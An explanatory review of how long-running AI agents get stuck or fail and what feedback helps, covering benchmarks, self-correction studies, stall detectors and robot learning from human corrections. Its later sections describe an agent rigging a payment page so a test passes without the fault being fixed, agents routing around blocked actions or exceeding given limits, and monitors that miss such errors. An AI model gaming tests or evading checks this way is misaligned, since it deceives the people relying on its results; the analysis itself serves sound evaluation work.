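Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks, using failed runs that another team had annotated. They estimated that earlier errors appeared to lead to more errors in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household test ALFWorld. These figures are rough because the researchers judged each case by reading it and couldn't change the agents' histories to test the cause.

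### How many failures are loops

MAST, a University of California, Berkeley taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, includes a category for repeated steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies it to agents that investigate technical faults and reports that step repetition made up 15.7% of failures. It was the most common failure for every model in the study, though GPT-OSS-120B had 86 instances and Gemini 3 Flash had only 36.

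Repetition isn't always a fault. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Programmers also rerun the same test after each change. A monitor that stopped an agent whenever it repeated a step would interrupt many runs that were going well. A better monitor would also check whether anything had changed since the last attempt.

Stronger models seem to fail differently from weaker ones. *WorldBench* (2026) sorts each failed run into one of five categories. The weakest models often ran out of steps, which accounted for up to 43% of one model's failures. Stronger models' most common failure was a wrong output. As models improve, a larger share of their failures may therefore be silent errors, which a loop detector can't catch.

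METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write text versions of two complicated card games (METR, 2026). The games were mostly playable, but the author kept finding faults on closer inspection, and remarked that models' work often looks good at first but worse the more closely one examines it.

### Current scores on long tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report while new emails arrive. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that the two main scores are binary accuracy, which counts only tasks completed in full, and partial accuracy, which also gives credit for unfinished work.

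In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. On an older version of the test, where tasks take people about two minutes, the same model scored 83.5%. Within the new test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in this comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

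The agents were generally good at clicking and writing code. They more often failed because they lost track of instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and fixing them.

Scores have risen since June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports partial scores of 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which should be compared with 54.8% rather than 20.6%. An agent can have a high partial score and still complete few tasks. The tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would have a partial score of about 95% but complete only 25% of the tasks.

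METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled human. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its figures can no longer distinguish between the best models.

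METR's horizon for one model is 16 hours, yet a different model completes only a fifth of OSWorld 2.0 tasks lasting an hour or two. The gap is partly due to the models and partly due to the tasks. METR's horizon is based largely on software tasks, whereas OSWorld 2.0 includes moving screens, visual work and incomplete information, so a horizon measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. Even among the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 30 minutes, 44% were hard for the agents.

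AI agents also struggle with long games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* uses a complex card game in which an expert achieves about 20 of 21 objectives. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved far fewer, even with a detailed strategy guide.

### Where the comparison with driving holds

Software agents and self-driving cars both have to deal with the results of their own earlier actions. An error in an agent's own notes can lead it further and further from anything useful, much as a small steering error can make a car drift.

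Some software changes while an agent is deciding what to do. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the screen. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A remote driver with a slow connection similarly reacts to an outdated view of the road.

Most software doesn't change while an agent decides what to do. If an agent working on a shop's website spends a minute on its next step, the files stay the same, and a harness can save a copy and restore it after a mistake. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 800 metres in that minute, stopping may put it in danger, and nobody can undo a collision.

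Agents can also do things that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent published a project's code with a secret access key still in it. Deleting the file wouldn't help if somebody had already copied the key.

Chow's rule suggests that an agent should be quicker to ask before acting when a mistake would do more harm. If restoring a file is ten times as much trouble as asking its owner a question, the agent should ask only when its chance of error is above 10%. The threshold should be much lower for an email to every customer, because a mistake there does far more harm. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 often asked too little. In a visa task with missing financial evidence, the weaker agents submitted an incomplete application even though they could have asked a simulated user for the documents.

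## Which feedback gets a stuck agent moving again

An agent can make mistakes and still finish a long task if it repairs most of them. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each step goes right 99% of the time. An agent that never repairs anything has a 37% chance of finishing without a lasting error (0.99^100). If it repairs nine errors in ten, one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance rises to 90% (0.999^100).

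In general, if the error rate per step is *ε* and the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of completing *t* steps is

(1 − *ε*(1 − *r*))^*t*.

| Share of errors repaired (*ε* = 1%) | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that checking for errors never introduces new ones. Suppose the agent catches nine errors in ten but also spoils one correct step in 100 by "repairing" it. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 33%, lower than if it had never checked. Feedback therefore has to help the agent tell bad steps from good ones.

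### What different kinds of feedback add

An agent repairing a shop's payment page could get several kinds of feedback. The table ranks them roughly by how much new information they provide.

| Feedback | Shop example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| An answer from a person | The owner explains that the shop changed banks on Monday | Facts the agent can't find with its tools |
| A detailed error message | The payment program reports an expired key on line 212 | The type and location of the fault |
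| A pass or fail | A test purchase fails | Whether the latest change worked |
| A vote among separate attempts | Four of five fresh attempts blame the same setting | The conclusion the model reaches most often |
| A second look at its own work | The agent rereads its repair | Nothing from outside, though the agent may notice something it missed |

A yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of equally likely causes. With 64 possible causes, the agent needs at least six such results to be sure of finding the right one, while an error message that names the faulty line might be enough by itself.

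The ranking has exceptions, because people can be wrong and an error message may point to a symptom far from its cause. But the result of an outside check doesn't depend on what the model believes. If the agent has written in its notes that the bank's server is down, rereading them will support that belief, while a successful connection to the server will contradict it.

### Can a model correct itself?

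Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-review without outside information. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and had it answer again. In another version, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the process as soon as the model was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With correct answers used to stop |
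|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

Self-review lowered accuracy in every row. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On the multiple-choice common-sense questions, the wrong options often looked plausible, and the request for a review may have pushed the model to switch. In the last column, the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so even guessing at random among the remaining options would have improved accuracy.

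This affects how to interpret Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads its notes before trying again. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion's reported question-answering results relied on using the correct answers to tell the agent when it had failed. On the same set of 100 questions, they found that GPT-4 improved from 49% to 59% with that signal but fell to 43% after two reviews without it. Some agents can get such a signal in practice. A programming agent can often run tests, and a robot's camera may show that a box is still flat. The method is much less useful for an agent that has no way to tell whether it failed.

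Several copies of a model can also criticise one another's answers. On school maths, a single answer scored 76.7%, and this kind of debate scored 83.0% with nine responses per question. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so the improvement from debate apparently came from the extra attempts rather than the criticism.

### Have reasoning models changed this?

Those experiments used models from 2023. Reasoning models can notice and correct an error while still working towards an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without special reasoning training could recover from errors that researchers planted in their reasoning. Reviewing a finished answer is a different task, however, and recent results on it are mixed.

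Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models, some trained for reasoning, on reading comprehension, school maths and questions about cause and effect. Revision without outside feedback lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*,

where *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. A reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got about 79.5% of the maths questions right at first. It then corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, for a gain of 6.5 percentage points.

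Revision would lower the accuracy of a stronger model with the same *R* and *H* from 95% to 93.4%, because the model would have few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. At those rates, revision helps only if the first answers are less than 92% accurate. A better model therefore also needs to get better at leaving correct answers alone. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5%, corrected 27 maths answers and spoiled 31. But a length limit cut off about half of its first attempts at reasoning, so this result may not hold without the limit.

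One solution is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small programs to predict from a model's first answer whether revising it would help. One model's accuracy on reading questions fell from 81% to 72% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86% when a program chose which answers to revise. For another model, revising every answer raised accuracy on cause-and-effect questions from 56% to 84%, but accuracy stayed at 56% when a program chose. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

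Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that how much a model gains from reviewing its own answers depends on the type of task. The clearest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%.

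On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right, but 9.3% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single correct answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse.

These results are consistent with the earlier failures. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to check an answer, so a model reviewing its work can find new evidence without outside help. A question about an obscure fact doesn't contain that information, and a model that misremembers the fact will probably do so again. More thinking may not help either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that when small models try to correct themselves, longer reasoning is associated with lower accuracy beyond some point, although harder questions may cause both the longer reasoning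 and the lower accuracy.

Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less from a separate review because they already correct themselves while reasoning. If so, reasoning training has improved first answers but has not made a separate review much more valuable. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and all used short questions or games. For long tasks, the practical lesson is to give the agent something to check its work against, such as a list of requirements or a test it can run.

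### How an automatic stall detector works

A stuck agent can't use better feedback until something interrupts it. OpenHands, an open-source system for building software agents, includes a program that watches for repetition. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* explains the process:

1. The system records each of the agent's actions, the result, and any messages.
2. The detector looks at everything since the user's last message.
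3. It compares the content of these events and ignores details such as timestamps and identification numbers.
4. It checks for five patterns.
5. If it finds one, it marks the agent as stuck. The system can then stop the agent or try to correct the problem.

| Pattern | When the detector reacts |
|---|---|
| The same action produces the same result | After 4 times |
| The same action produces an error | After 3 times |
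| The agent sends messages without progress or a reply from the user | After 3 in a row |
| Two pairs of actions and results alternate | After 6 cycles |
| The context repeatedly exceeds its maximum length | No number given |

An agent that would have run the same failed test purchase 40 times would trigger the detector after the fourth. But the detector can miss a loop if the attempts differ slightly. For example, the results no longer match if the shop's website prints a new order number each time. OpenHands also compares the agent's reasoning for each action, so the same command with a differently worded explanation may count as a new action.

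The detector can also interrupt useful work. An agent waiting for a 20-minute job might check on it four times and get "still running" each time. Raising the threshold would reduce such false alarms but let real loops run longer.

OpenRouter connects programs to many companies' models, and its *Doom loop detection* describes different rules. Five identical requests sent at once count as one, because the model hasn't yet seen a result. The count resets if the agent changes the request, but not if it uses other tools in between. These rules catch an agent that repeats a web search after a few unrelated actions, but they would also count a coding agent's reruns of the same test after it edits a file.

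Both detectors look for repetition, so they may never catch an agent that spends hours trying different ways to give tea to a guard who doesn't want any. To catch that, someone has to define what counts as progress in the task, such as earning a new badge in a game or passing another test, and set an alarm for when the agent goes a long time without making any.

### What to do after a stall

Repeating the last action will probably produce the same result, so the system has to change something. It can restart the agent, shorten its record, restore a saved state or ask a person for help. The best choice depends on what caused the stall.

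A restart gives the agent an empty context. This removes false beliefs and the record of past errors, which can itself lead a model to make more errors, but it also removes anything useful the agent has learned. Restarts work best when failures are largely due to chance. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 78% of the time. A restart won't help an agent that needs a password it doesn't have, because every attempt will fail.

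Summarizing the record keeps some of what the agent has learned, but the stuck agent writes the summary and may include the belief that caused the trouble. A safer summary would separate test results from guesses and keep the user's original instructions word for word. The agent would then be less likely to forget, for example, that it mustn't change any prices.

Restoring a saved state undoes damage to files, which neither a restart nor a shorter record can do. The system should also tell the agent what it tried and why that failed, or the agent may try the same thing again. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone by restoring a saved state. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. But if every action had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100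 actions would contain at least one. A copy saved just before an irreversible action can't undo it, so another check or a question should come before the action.

Asking a person is the only one of these options that can supply a missing password or settle what the user wants, but it is also the slowest. Under Chow's rule, a stall still strengthens the case for asking, because the agent has already failed to make progress alone.

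### How people and agents share the work

The Anthropic study also examined how people work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, and new users in roughly 20%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

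As tasks became more complex, Claude's questions increased faster than users' interruptions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The reasons for stopping differed:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
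| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude mostly asks about things it knows it lacks. The corrections in the users' column probably address many silent errors, which Claude would not have asked about. Users can catch these errors by watching the work, but not by only answering questions.

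Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Claude also classified the data, and the sessions were mostly about software, which is unusually easy to test. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Both changes could be due to better models or to users learning to give clearer instructions.

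The arrangement described in the study is already changing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check will replace most requests for approval. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another route when an action is blocked. Anthropic says the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests. However, fewer people will see each step, so they may miss more errors that pose no security risk but are wrong for the task. A persistent agent may also go past a limit it was given.

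Agents often still need human help with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The report also says that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction.

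The figure doesn't measure how often agents got stuck, because a researcher might also intervene to change the request. It excludes tasks with unclear outcomes, and an AI system judged which tasks succeeded. But it shows why scores from tests that allow no help can understate what a person and an agent achieve together, and why successes at work, where people can help, can overstate what the agent would achieve alone.

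### Robots that learn from corrections

A person can free a stuck robot by taking over its controls, and developers can then train the robot on the recording. In this form of DAgger, the expert controls the robot and can therefore see the effect of each command.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined such corrections with practice. Their method, called RECAP, has four steps:

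1. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. Software uses these predictions to label the robot's actions "positive" or "negative", and the policy trains on both kinds with the labels attached.
4. When the robot works, the policy receives the label "positive", so it tends to choose the kind of action that earned that label.

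Suppose the network predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs another 400 steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 320. The robot is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction, so its actions are labelled good. If it had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 450, it would be 100 steps behind, and its actions would be labelled bad. These labels let the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them. A robot could perhaps also use the prediction to detect when it is stuck, since the predicted number of steps would stop falling when it made no progress.

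Practice and corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it had specially trained the robots to do.

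The results don't show how much of the improvement came from corrections. For assembling boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, and output doubled after two rounds. But robots folding T-shirts and shorts practiced without corrections, and their output still rose by 50%. In another test, a robot learned from practice alone to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and then did so 97% of the time.

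Amin and colleagues argue that corrections are best for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. But an operator who takes over disrupts the robot's work, and the quality of the corrections varies. Even a skilled operator can't easily teach the robot to move a little faster, which it learns better through practice.

Later work reduces the training needed for a new skill. Physical Intelligence has developed a method for delicate tasks that uses minutes or hours of real practice to improve a small policy attached to the main model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduces a general model that the company says performs as well as models trained for particular tasks. According to ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with ‘Untrained’ Skills* (2026), the company also says a person can coach the model in words to use an unfamiliar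 appliance. Such coaching could help a robot during the task, whereas a recorded correction helps only after more training.

Other researchers have pooled the experience of many robots. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports that 16 two-armed robots, learning from their own attempts and from human interventions, reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. The largest gains were on tasks lasting several minutes, where errors have more time to build up. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots, without additional expert actions, to measure how much a larger fleet can learn from its own experience.

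### When feedback is wrong

Bad feedback can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that language models performed worse after a user challenged their answers. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer gives no information about which answers are wrong, but a model may treat the question as a hint. The models in that study are old, but Zhang's 2026 results are similar. Stronger instructions to switch answers spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

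A wrong answer can do more harm when it is specific, because it gives the agent a reason to act. In Austin, a stopped Waymo drove past a loading school bus after a remote adviser wrongly answered "No" to its question. A software agent can often test an answer before relying on it. For example, if the shop's owner supplies a new bank key, the agent can test it with one small purchase before changing the live website.

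Tests can also mislead an agent by passing when the task isn't done. Suppose the agent changes the payment page so that it approves any order made with the test card. The test purchase now succeeds, but customers still can't pay. The agent may have done this deliberately to pass the test, or it may have misunderstood the fault.

The risk of accepting a wrong repair grows when an agent keeps trying until a test passes. Suppose the test accepts every correct repair and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the agent's repairs are correct, only about 1% of those that pass are wrong. On a harder fault, where only 5% of its repairs are correct, about 49% of those that pass are wrong. Each repeated attempt gives the agent another chance to pass the test with a wrong repair. Adding a second test that the agent can't see or edit would reduce the 49% to about 4.5%, if that test also accepts every correct repair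 and 5% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

Bad feedback during training can affect more than one task. RECAP labels every human correction "positive", which Amin and colleagues call reasonable if experts always correct well. If an operator's corrections regularly crease a sleeve, the policy is trained to treat the crease as good work, and the update passes this error to every robot that receives it. Developers could instead have the prediction network score corrections like any other action, but it might then give a good recovery a low score because its training data contained nothing similar.
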